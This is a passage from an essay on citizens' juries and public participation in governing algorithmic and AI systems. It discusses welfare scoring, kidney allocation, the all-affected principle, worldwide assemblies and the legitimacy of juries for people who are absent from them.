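The job-seekers were evenly split in private. The only group to approve the system consisted of four retired people, three of whom had opposed it at first. One of them said that it "won't affect us anymore, at least not in the employment office". Another said yes while leaning towards no. The group had also paid little attention to the model's factors and weights, which had led people elsewhere to change their minds. In another group, a social counsellor switched from yes to no after seeing that the model favoured men and counted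 caring duties only for women.

These groups were far too small to show how job-seekers or pensioners in general would vote, but the retired group illustrates what can happen when none of the participants has anything to lose.

The study also gives reason for caution about panels made up only of affected people. The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble with the material and with each other. None of their members solved more than two of the four tasks. One said "I'm too stupid for that", and another compared the explanations to letters from a court. In one of these groups, three of the five members still privately supported the system after the group had rejected it. Excluding higher-status people was not enough to produce a confident discussion. The Silicon Valley panel had three weekends and a professional facilitator, which probably helps explain why it went better.

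Organisers sometimes avoid these difficulties by asking staff to speak for the people they serve. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans, to choose ways of measuring the fairness of its loan recommendations. No borrowers took part. The researchers chose employees because they would act on the measurements, and because different employees knew the concerns of borrowers, lenders and local partners. That is sensible for designing an internal dashboard. But in the Austrian study, the professionals were much more hostile to the algorithm than the job-seekers were, so their votes would have been a poor substitute for the job-seekers' own.

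The objection that affected people are partial is strongest if they alone would have the final say, and much weaker as a reason to exclude them.

### Choosing which affected people to invite

Even when a group is easy to reach, organisers can invite the wrong part of it. In September 2023, soon after the live pilot of Smart Check, researchers held workshops with Amsterdam residents about digital rights. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes how the project combined an online survey, which drew 331 complete responses, with workshops for 30 people from vulnerable groups. The survey was meant to cover a broad range of residents, and the workshops to include people whom surveys tend to miss.

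Approval of air-quality sensors in public spaces was 94% to 96%, but most respondents rejected facial recognition in residential areas. They considered income data highly sensitive and largely off-limits. Workshop participants set some firm limits, such as opposing predictive systems for law enforcement and sensors in private or semi-private spaces, whatever the benefits. These instructions are clearer than those many AI juries have given, perhaps because participants discussed specific uses and the data each would need.

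However, the workshops mainly involved older residents and representatives of youth organisations. They may well be vulnerable to some technologies, but they are not the people a welfare algorithm scores. To learn about Smart Check, the city would have needed to invite benefit applicants. Better recruitment would not have fixed every problem. Fontes and Jansen also say that evaluations of Amsterdam's wider record on AI found that participation often came late and served mainly to consult people or legitimise policy.

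Disadvantages can also overlap. A migrant mother on welfare may have problems that neither a migrant man nor a Dutch mother would think to mention, which is what researchers mean by intersectionality. EU-CIEMBLY, a research project funded by the European Union, is testing ways to include such people in citizens' assemblies. According to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), the project has designed three pilots:

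- In Colchester, in England, affected communities helped to set the agenda from the outset. This pilot finished in early 2026.
- A national pilot is examining how recruitment and the choice of content can better reflect the experience of people who belong to several marginalised groups.
- A transnational pilot brings together people from across Europe who are deeply affected by insecure housing, in a version of the affected-only panel.

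The project's policy brief, published this September, warns that diverse recruitment alone can leave existing power relations in place. It recommends ongoing support such as childcare, transport and digital training, regular checks on whether members can take part fully, and long-term funding for the organisations that represent marginalised people. It also recommends that facilitators accept different ways of speaking and watch for differences in power.

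This advice fits what happened to the Austrian job-seekers, but most of it is about what organisers should do, and there is little evidence yet of how much difference it makes. For a welfare jury, Colchester's lesson is probably the easiest to apply. If applicants help write the charge, they can put parenthood or home visits on the agenda before anyone has fixed the list of groups to compare.

### How patients helped to settle the American kidney formula

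In the United States, affected people who were not chosen by lottery helped settle a trade-off in the formula that ranks patients waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. About 115,000 people were hoping for one in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). Tech Policy Press' *Voices in the Code* discusses researcher David Robinson's book about how the formula changed.

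In 2004, the national transplant network asked its kidney committee to develop a new rule, and the new system began in 2014, according to the conference slides *OK Google ASBH 2018* (2018). The old rule relied mostly on waiting time, which was easy to understand but could give a kidney that might last for decades to someone with only a few years to live.

An early proposal would have relied heavily on how many extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant. Suppose there are ten kidneys, and that a typical 30-year-old would gain 20 years from one and a typical 60-year-old would gain six. Giving all ten to the younger patients would produce 200 extra years of life, while giving five to each group would produce 130, which is 70 fewer.

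Patients, surgeons and statisticians discussed the idea at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, and it met strong objections because older people would have lost so much. The committee later proposed matching most kidneys to patients of roughly the donor's age, but dropped the plan after government lawyers cited the law against age discrimination.

The network finally adopted a compromise formula. It offers the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest mainly to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. For the rest, waiting time still counts most, with extra priority for patients who are hard to match. Waiting time now runs from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list years later. This particularly helped Black patients, who had often joined the list late. Simulations predicted more than 8,000 additional years of life from each year's transplants,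 a smaller gain than ranking by life-years alone could have achieved.

Weimer and Wilk (2016) call this process stakeholder rulemaking and think it shows how to bring evidence and values together. Robinson, in an article quoted in *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022), praises the transplant field's habit of being "brutally honest" about the lives its choices affect. The network published simulations showing which kinds of patients would gain or lose under each proposal, so patients could object to a specific result instead of a general principle. The committee could change the formula in response, and hospitals had to follow it. Few of the juries on AI have had either simulations like these or a body that could make binding changes in response.

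But the process took ten years, and medical professionals held most of the committee's seats. A patient who was too ill or too poor to travel to Dallas was less likely to be heard than one who could go. Random selection from the waiting list, with travel and care paid for, might have brought in a wider range of patients. A jury of the general public would also have had something to add, since the kidneys come from the public.

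The network has changed the formula several times since. In 2021 it abolished local boundaries, and kidneys now go first to patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. In 2022 it banned a common laboratory equation that used race to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked. For the same test result, the equation rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than other patients', so many Black patients qualified for the waiting list later. From 2023, hospitals had to restore the lost waiting time, and more than 14,000 Black patients had received a correction by spring 2024. Later that year, the network removed race from the score it uses to predict how long a donated kidney will last.

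Throughout the long negotiation over the formula, participants argued openly about age and waiting time while the race-based equation, applied earlier in the process, kept some patients from starting to accrue waiting time. A jury on a welfare algorithm could make the same mistake if it examined the threshold closely but never asked how investigators had labelled the old cases.

The network has also been working on a single score to replace the present categories. As part of this work, it asked patients, relatives and professionals to compare competing priorities in pairs. A jury could use a similar method to find a trade-off rate.

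None of this gives patients a say in who gets onto the list. Each transplant hospital has its own selection committee, and in November 2025 three doctors argued in the medical journal JAMA that these committees still exclude patients and their families from crucial decisions (OpenNotes, *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees*, 2025). In *False Hope When Waiting Your Turn Isn’t Fair*, a retired transplant coordinator writes of "hidden discriminations" that influence who receives a transplant. People on the waiting list have a place in the system and organisations that speak for them, but patients whom no doctor refers have neither, and may not know there was a decision to challenge.

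## When affected people are scattered, unaware or outside the jurisdiction

Reserved seats, affected-only panels and linked juries all start from a list of people to invite. Welfare departments and transplant networks have such lists. But many AI systems affect people whom nobody could list, because they don't know about the system, live in another country, or have nothing in common except how a model treats them.

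### Five ways to be absent

- Some people do not know that a system has scored them. Card companies score payments for the risk of fraud, and a customer whose payment fails may simply blame the card reader.
- Some groups exist only as a pattern in a model. A fraud model might learn to distrust people who recently moved house, shop late at night and pay by phone. These people have no name for themselves and no organisation, and they don't know that they belong together.
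- Some people live outside the jurisdiction. A hospital in Nairobi might transcribe its consultations with a model from California, where its patients have no vote.
- Some people will apply in the future. If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check, many of the people it scored in 2028 would still have had jobs, or been at school, when a jury met in 2022.
- Some people use a general-purpose model that has no fixed setting. One chatbot can summarise a medical consultation, mark an essay and sort job applications, so nobody can say which errors matter, or to whom, until someone chooses a use. Sorting job applications also affects people who have never opened the chatbot.

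A foreign model might decline a Nairobi shopper's payment because of a pattern she does not know she fits. She could then be absent from a citizens' jury on that model for three reasons at once: she lives outside the jurisdiction, she is unaware of how the model affected her, and the other people it affects are scattered.

### Goodin's argument that everyone is affected

The all-affected principle seems the obvious guide to who is missing. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its best-known modern version comes from Robert Dahl, who thought it the best general principle of inclusion anyone was likely to find. Dahl also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American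 elections because the results affected them so much.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin took this much further in 2007, as Lagerspetz's *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) explains. Suppose an AI company can afford to improve its model in either Swahili or Tamil this year. Only speakers of the language it chooses will notice a change. If only people whose situation actually changes had a say, the electorate would depend on the result, and nobody could know who was entitled to vote until after the vote.

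The natural solution is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, so both groups of speakers get a say. But if the options also include spending the money on Hindi, on lower prices or on something unrelated to AI, almost anyone in the world could gain or lose. Goodin accepts this and concludes that the ideal would be to give nearly everyone on earth "a vote on virtually everything". He admits this is impractical and wants to find the nearest feasible arrangement.

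Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which is what the principle was adopted to do. The idea of a nearest arrangement doesn't help much either. If all of humanity can't decide something, it doesn't follow that a country should decide it rather than a town, because the reasons against a worldwide vote may also count against a national one.

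The argument matters for juries because whoever writes the charge sets the options, and so partly decides who counts as affected. If Amsterdam had asked a jury only which fairness measure Smart Check should satisfy, the decision would have affected applicants. If the charge had also included Hans de Zwart's proposed search for people who miss out on benefits, all of those people would have had a stake too.

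Goodin also believes that including too many people does no harm. If a decision affects 1,000 people and a million others with nothing at stake also vote, he expects the million to vote more or less at random and cancel each other out, which leaves the decision to the 1,000. Lagerspetz replies that people with nothing at stake often vote on prejudice or on trivial or mistaken interests.

Random votes also don't reliably cancel out. If a million people vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so a unanimous affected group of 1,000 would still lose about one time in six. If 501,000 of the million voted against the group, it would always lose by 1,000 votes. The two welfare applicants on a jury with 23 other residents face the same problem on a smaller scale.

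### Counting only the people a rule binds

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which entitles those who have to obey a rule to a say in it. It has a long history in campaigns for the vote. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The principle seems easier to apply, since a government usually knows whom its laws bind.

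Suppose a company in California trains one general-purpose model that people in 150 countries use. It has to decide how much accuracy to give up to make the model's errors more equal across languages. The principles would give a say to very different people:

| Principle | Who gets a say |
|---|---|
| All-affected, counting actual effects | People whose treatment the decision changes, whom nobody can identify until the company has decided |
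| All-affected, counting possible effects | Almost everyone in the world, including people who have never used the model |
| All-subjected, applied to a state's AI law | The residents and companies that the law binds, but not a user abroad |
| All-subjected, extended to the company's own rules | Users who accept its terms, but not a job applicant whose employer uses the model |

The all-subjected principle leaves out the job applicant under either version, although a mistake could keep her from getting a job. Its boundaries are also less clear than they seem. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so under the principle these foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. By the same logic, a Californian developer bound by a European law on AI would get a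 say in it, but the developer's Indian customer would not. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that it may be best to treat the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one.

One way to make a worldwide electorate less absurd is to give people more influence when they have more to lose. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses three criteria for weighting votes. Under one, a person's vote counts for more the more a decision affects her. Under another, everyone has the same total voting power and chooses how to divide it among decisions. For example, someone on benefits with 100 votes to divide among ten AI systems might give 60 to the welfare model. But people can only give votes to systems they have heard of. The customer who blamed the card reader would give none to the fraud model, and its developer could wrongly conclude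 that she didn't care about it.

Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision damages someone's important interests and she cannot influence it, that is a reason to investigate. The remedy could be a right, or a duty on the decision-maker to examine the effects on her, rather than a vote. This seems the most workable version of the principle for AI. Anna Stilz, one of the contributors they introduce, warns that a minority can have votes and still be unable to defend its interests, and that people in a worldwide electorate may lack the information to use their votes well. A Swahili speaker would probably benefit more from an enforceable standard for a model's performance in Swahili than from one vote among eight billion.

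### What could make a jury legitimate to outsiders

No jury can include everyone it affects, so outsiders need some other reason to accept its decisions. *Legitimacy problems in deliberative democracy* (Parkinson, 2003) starts from the classic theory that a decision is legitimate to the extent that everyone subject to it agrees after taking part in real deliberation. Such participation is hardly possible in a city, let alone in the world. Parkinson's thesis, *The legitimation of deliberative democracy*, examines four exercises in Britain's National Health Service and proposes that representation and publicity can link the people inside a forum to those outside. Publicity lets outsiders see and judge the reasons.

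Representation normally depends on authorisation and accountability. People authorise a politician by electing her and hold her to account by voting her out. Parkinson argued that random selection removes both, and that a jury without them can gather information but cannot represent anyone. An outsider might accept a jury's verdict because she authorised the jury, because it answers to her, or because its public reasons persuade her.

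In *Interpretative Interactions*, Khoban (2021) thinks Parkinson's view relies too much on elections. A constitution could authorise juries in advance, or people could be said to consent because the lottery selects people like them. Public trust is another sign of approval. In British Columbia, most citizens saw the members of the assembly on electoral reform as ordinary people with the public interest in mind.

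These replies work fairly well for residents who do not know that a system has scored them, because those residents can still vote for the council that sets up the jury. Prior consent does not work for the patient in Nairobi, who has no part in California's constitution or elections. It covers future applicants only if they are already old enough to vote. As Lagerspetz notes, people who do not yet exist cannot authorise anyone. If nobody knows about a group, nobody can tell whether a lottery has selected "people like them". Users of a general-purpose model have no common legislature, and clicking to accept a company's terms is weak consent to decisions the company has not yet made.

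Khoban follows Jane Mansbridge in arguing that representatives can be accountable to people by explaining their decisions, even if nobody can dismiss them. But someone has to ask for the explanation. People who don't know they are affected won't ask, and members of a hidden group can't ask as a group. People outside the jurisdiction can write to the jury, but it has no duty to reply. The jury will have disbanded by the time a future applicant wants an explanation, so a permanent office would have to keep the record and answer for the decision. With a general-purpose model, the jury may have approved a sensible principle while a different company chose the use that caused harm.

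Public reasons can more easily reach people in other countries and later years. The patient in Nairobi can read a jury's report, and so can someone who applies for welfare in 2028. But Parkinson found that the media could transmit only a fairly narrow range of arguments. A report is also of little use to someone who doesn't realise it concerns her. Even if she reads it and finds it unconvincing, she may have no way to reject it, so Lafont's objection to binding juries also applies to people who don't live in the city.

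### Sampling the world

If a system affects people everywhere, organisers could draw the jury from the whole world. No list of the world's residents exists, so they would have to combine many imperfect lists. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from 8.2 billion has one seat for every 8.2 million. It would have no member from a country of five million people about 54% of the time, and would have about a 1% chance of including anyone from a hidden group of 100,000.

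Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes starting with a much larger consultation through the AI platforms. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June. People would tell AI models what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and the models would draft a kind of world constitution for AI within months. People would then test and correct the draft in live online discussions facilitated by AI. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could amend or replace the earlier versions. As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, no court could enforce the text, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations.

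Companies have already collected opinions on a large scale, and Meta's projects show that people can deliberate online across borders. In 2022 Meta gathered almost 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries.

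Landemore concedes that a document from a large but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early democratic constitutions that men wrote without women. Later generations corrected those constitutions, but the women who lived under them in the meantime had good reason to complain. Consulting users also misses affected people who are not users, such as a job applicant whose CV is sorted by an employer's chatbot. The later stages could reach such people if the organisers do not recruit through the same platforms.

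In an earlier essay from Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that citizens from all over the world replace, or join, the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That would have given them direct control over decisions at a single company.

The most ambitious plan concerns the speed of AI development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), co-written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the companies and their governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave and be certain of catching a hare, but they would all rather have the stag, so a hunter who trusts the others will wait. Similarly, a company or country might slow down if it were sure its rivals were doing the same.

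Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators have begun to provide verification, but those who are brought in by the companies and judge by the companies' own limits cannot reassure a rival government. They therefore argue for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge different proposals, which is a reason to want something more deliberative.

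A worldwide assembly suits this question unusually well, because a dangerous AI system could affect almost anyone and there is a single pace to decide on. It is unclear whether the US and Chinese governments would trust the assembly, whose members could not inspect a model themselves and would have to rely on evaluators' reports. It would be much less useful for setting a bias trade-off in one bank's fraud model, because most members would have no connection with the bank or its customers.

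### Many local assemblies

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several other designs. In one, an independent world assembly chosen by lot would work alongside community assemblies that people organise for themselves. In another, regional panels would meet before international summits and send delegates.

The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for both global deliberation and community assemblies, with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat. It launched a white paper around meetings in Geneva in July 2026, then published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. In September it ran workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This work is mainly preparation so far, and it is too early to know whether the assemblies will change any decisions. The campaign's supporters include research institutes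 and community groups from several continents, as well as Missions Publiques, the consultancy that had lobbied for the European panel on technology. The campaign will therefore need safeguards against organisers who benefit from more assemblies.

Local meetings are easier to reach than meetings in Geneva, and people can speak their own languages there and discuss uses of AI that they recognise. But self-organised assemblies will attract people who already care about AI, and people who do not know that a model has scored them have no reason to organise one.

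Someone must also combine the results. Suppose assemblies in three countries limit the gap in a model's error rates to two, five and 12 percentage points respectively. A worldwide limit of two satisfies all three, but it imposes its trade-offs on people who would have accepted 12. The median, five, exceeds one country's limit. Landemore suggests reporting regional differences openly, for example between a Western emphasis on individual privacy and a greater interest in development and control over data in Africa and India. Letting each country have its own setting wherever the model allows it would be better still, because nobody would have to combine the answers.

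### Participation when a model has no fixed use

That solution requires a setting to adjust, and a general-purpose model has no false positive rate until someone gives it a task. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, examined how developers involve outsiders in building such models. The methods included paid workers comparing pairs of answers, public input into written rules, outside experts searching for weaknesses, and consultations in particular fields such as maternal health. Most of these methods let people express opinions but left every important decision to the developer, including whether to release the model and what others could use it for.

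Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. First, companies have little incentive to share control, because they answer to shareholders and deny liability for what others do with their products. Second, even for a public-spirited developer, useful participation depends on knowledge of a particular place or job, while these models are supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether a model should prioritize respect over clarity in general.

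Public input can still do some good within this limit, as the Collective Constitutional AI experiment showed, but its participants could not decide how the company used the result.

As a remedy, the researchers propose dividing participation into three layers, named after the parts of a floor. The "foundation" is the general model. Above it, the "subfloor" consists of shared data, standards and audits for one field, ideally controlled by non-profits, unions or local governments. The "surface" is one use of the model in one place.

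Software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients may use a general model from a company that knows little about how a particular community speaks. Patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared speech model, and list the harms that auditors should look for. Patients and staff at each clinic would then decide whether to accept or refuse the software, and the clinic would not have to repeat the basic tests.

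A citizens' jury fits best at the clinic level, where the patients are known, errors can be measured and someone can change the setting. The shared body could set a minimum standard, for example that no dialect may have more than twice the error rate of another, and local juries could set stricter ones. Patients whose model comes from abroad would then also have part of the decision made in their own country.

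The researchers' card fraud example applies to people who do not know that a model has scored them. Customers from groups at high risk of wrongful refusals would make test purchases, the public could report problems to a hotline, and organisations could submit accounts of their members' experiences. Working groups of advocates and people who have experienced these problems would look for patterns and write guidance. They could meet under the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, an industry body whose guidance companies already receive. The process could give early warning when a model starts to decline payments because of a spurious correlation.

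These examples are all hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who would be responsible when a general model, a shared standard and a local product all contribute to a harm. They also acknowledge that a body with a very wide remit, such as the whole English language, would recreate the original centralisation, and that participation takes time from people who may have little to spare. One could add that, in the card example, an industry council might be slow to publish evidence against its own members, since these companies prefer to evaluate their systems in private.

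### Advocates and simulated stand-ins

Organisers could appoint an advocate to speak for people who cannot attend. For example, an advocate for future applicants could have asked a jury on Smart Check what would happen if the model's bias changed after launch. Lagerspetz accepts that an advocate may improve a decision, but does not regard this as participation, because the people being spoken for cannot choose or dismiss the advocate.

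Good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard either. Fung and Gray describe an AIDS treatment programme in Botswana on which the Gates Foundation spent some $100 million. AIDS deaths fell significantly, while infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics blame the programme for drawing doctors and nurses away from primary care with higher pay. Whether or not they are right, people in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the foundation's choices. An advocate for absent people could make the same kind of mistake by concentrating on the harm she knows best. Appointing two advocates with different priorities would help, as would publishing what each asked for, so that people affected later can say what the advocates missed.

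Software could also stand in for absent people. Jury learning already simulates the judgements of individual raters, and an organiser might ask a language model how a Kenyan patient or a future welfare applicant would vote. This is inexpensive and could help a jury find objections before it meets. But Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, in some cases more secular or individualist than any society, and they tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists across the world.

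Those results concern the values that models themselves display, so a model with detailed information about a particular person might imitate her better. Compression could still be a serious problem. If 70% of people in a town oppose a system, and software gives every simulated resident the most likely answer, the town will appear unanimous. An organiser needs to hear from the 30% who disagree. Hidden groups are even harder to simulate, because no survey has questioned their members as a group.

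The main objection to simulated applicants would remain even with better software. A simulated applicant cannot authorise a jury, complain about it or suffer from its mistakes, and output that accepts the jury's reasons doesn't show that the real applicant would accept them. Organisers can reasonably use simulations to prepare questions for witnesses but should not count their output as votes.

### Notice and appeal after launch

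Some people who were absent from the jury will become easy to find once the system makes a decision about them. If the bank tells a customer that a model declined her payment and explains how to challenge the decision, she is no longer unaware. She doesn't have to sit on a jury or take an interest in AI. The notice also meets Wong's condition that people can challenge a decision they had no part in. It can't give a full account of the warning signs, because a fraudster could use that to avoid them.

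Individual appeals may not reveal a wider problem. Suppose a model wrongly declines payments from 10,000 people who fit the same pattern, 500 of them suspect a mistake, and 100 of those complain. If the complaints are split evenly among ten banks, each bank will probably notice nothing, but a shared office with all 100 complaints and the payment records might see the pattern.

Auditors can also look for hidden groups directly, by comparing error rates across many combinations of features. If they test 2,000 combinations at the usual 5% significance level and the model's true error rate is the same for all of them, they can expect about 100 false alarms by chance, so they would need to check each flagged group again on new data. If the difference appears again, organisers could invite some of the group's members to say whether the error is a nuisance or a serious harm, and reopen the jury's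 decision if necessary.

An appeal usually changes the result for one person and leaves the threshold alone. It also comes after the harm, and a foreign customer may have no authority to appeal to. A jury could reduce these problems by deciding in advance how many successful appeals should trigger a review. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a similar division of work for emergencies, with an assembly setting the limits within which officials may act quickly. It also suggests that assemblies could review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The later review matters more for future applicants, because some of them can take part by then.

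The table matches each kind of absence with the repair that seems most promising.

| Kind of absence | Legitimacy condition broken | Best available repair | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not know that a system scored them | Accountability and public reasons, since they cannot question a decision they have not heard of | A notice with each harmful decision, and a shared complaints office | Many people will ignore the notice, and it cannot reveal every reason |
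| Groups that exist only as a pattern in a model | All three, until someone finds the group | Audits that search for clusters of errors, followed by invitations to the people in them | Small groups escape detection, and retraining can create new ones |
| People in other countries | Authorisation, and accountability if nobody has to answer them | Local juries with power over local settings, and a right of appeal at home | The developer still controls the general model from abroad |
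| Future applicants | Authorisation for those too young to vote, and accountability once the jurors have left | Advocates at the start, a permanent record, and a later jury that can reopen the decision | The earliest applicants bear the errors before the review |
| Users of a general-purpose model, and people on whom others use it | Authorisation, because they share no legislature, and accountability, because responsibility is divided | Juries on particular uses, with minimum standards for each field | New uses can spread before anyone convenes a jury |
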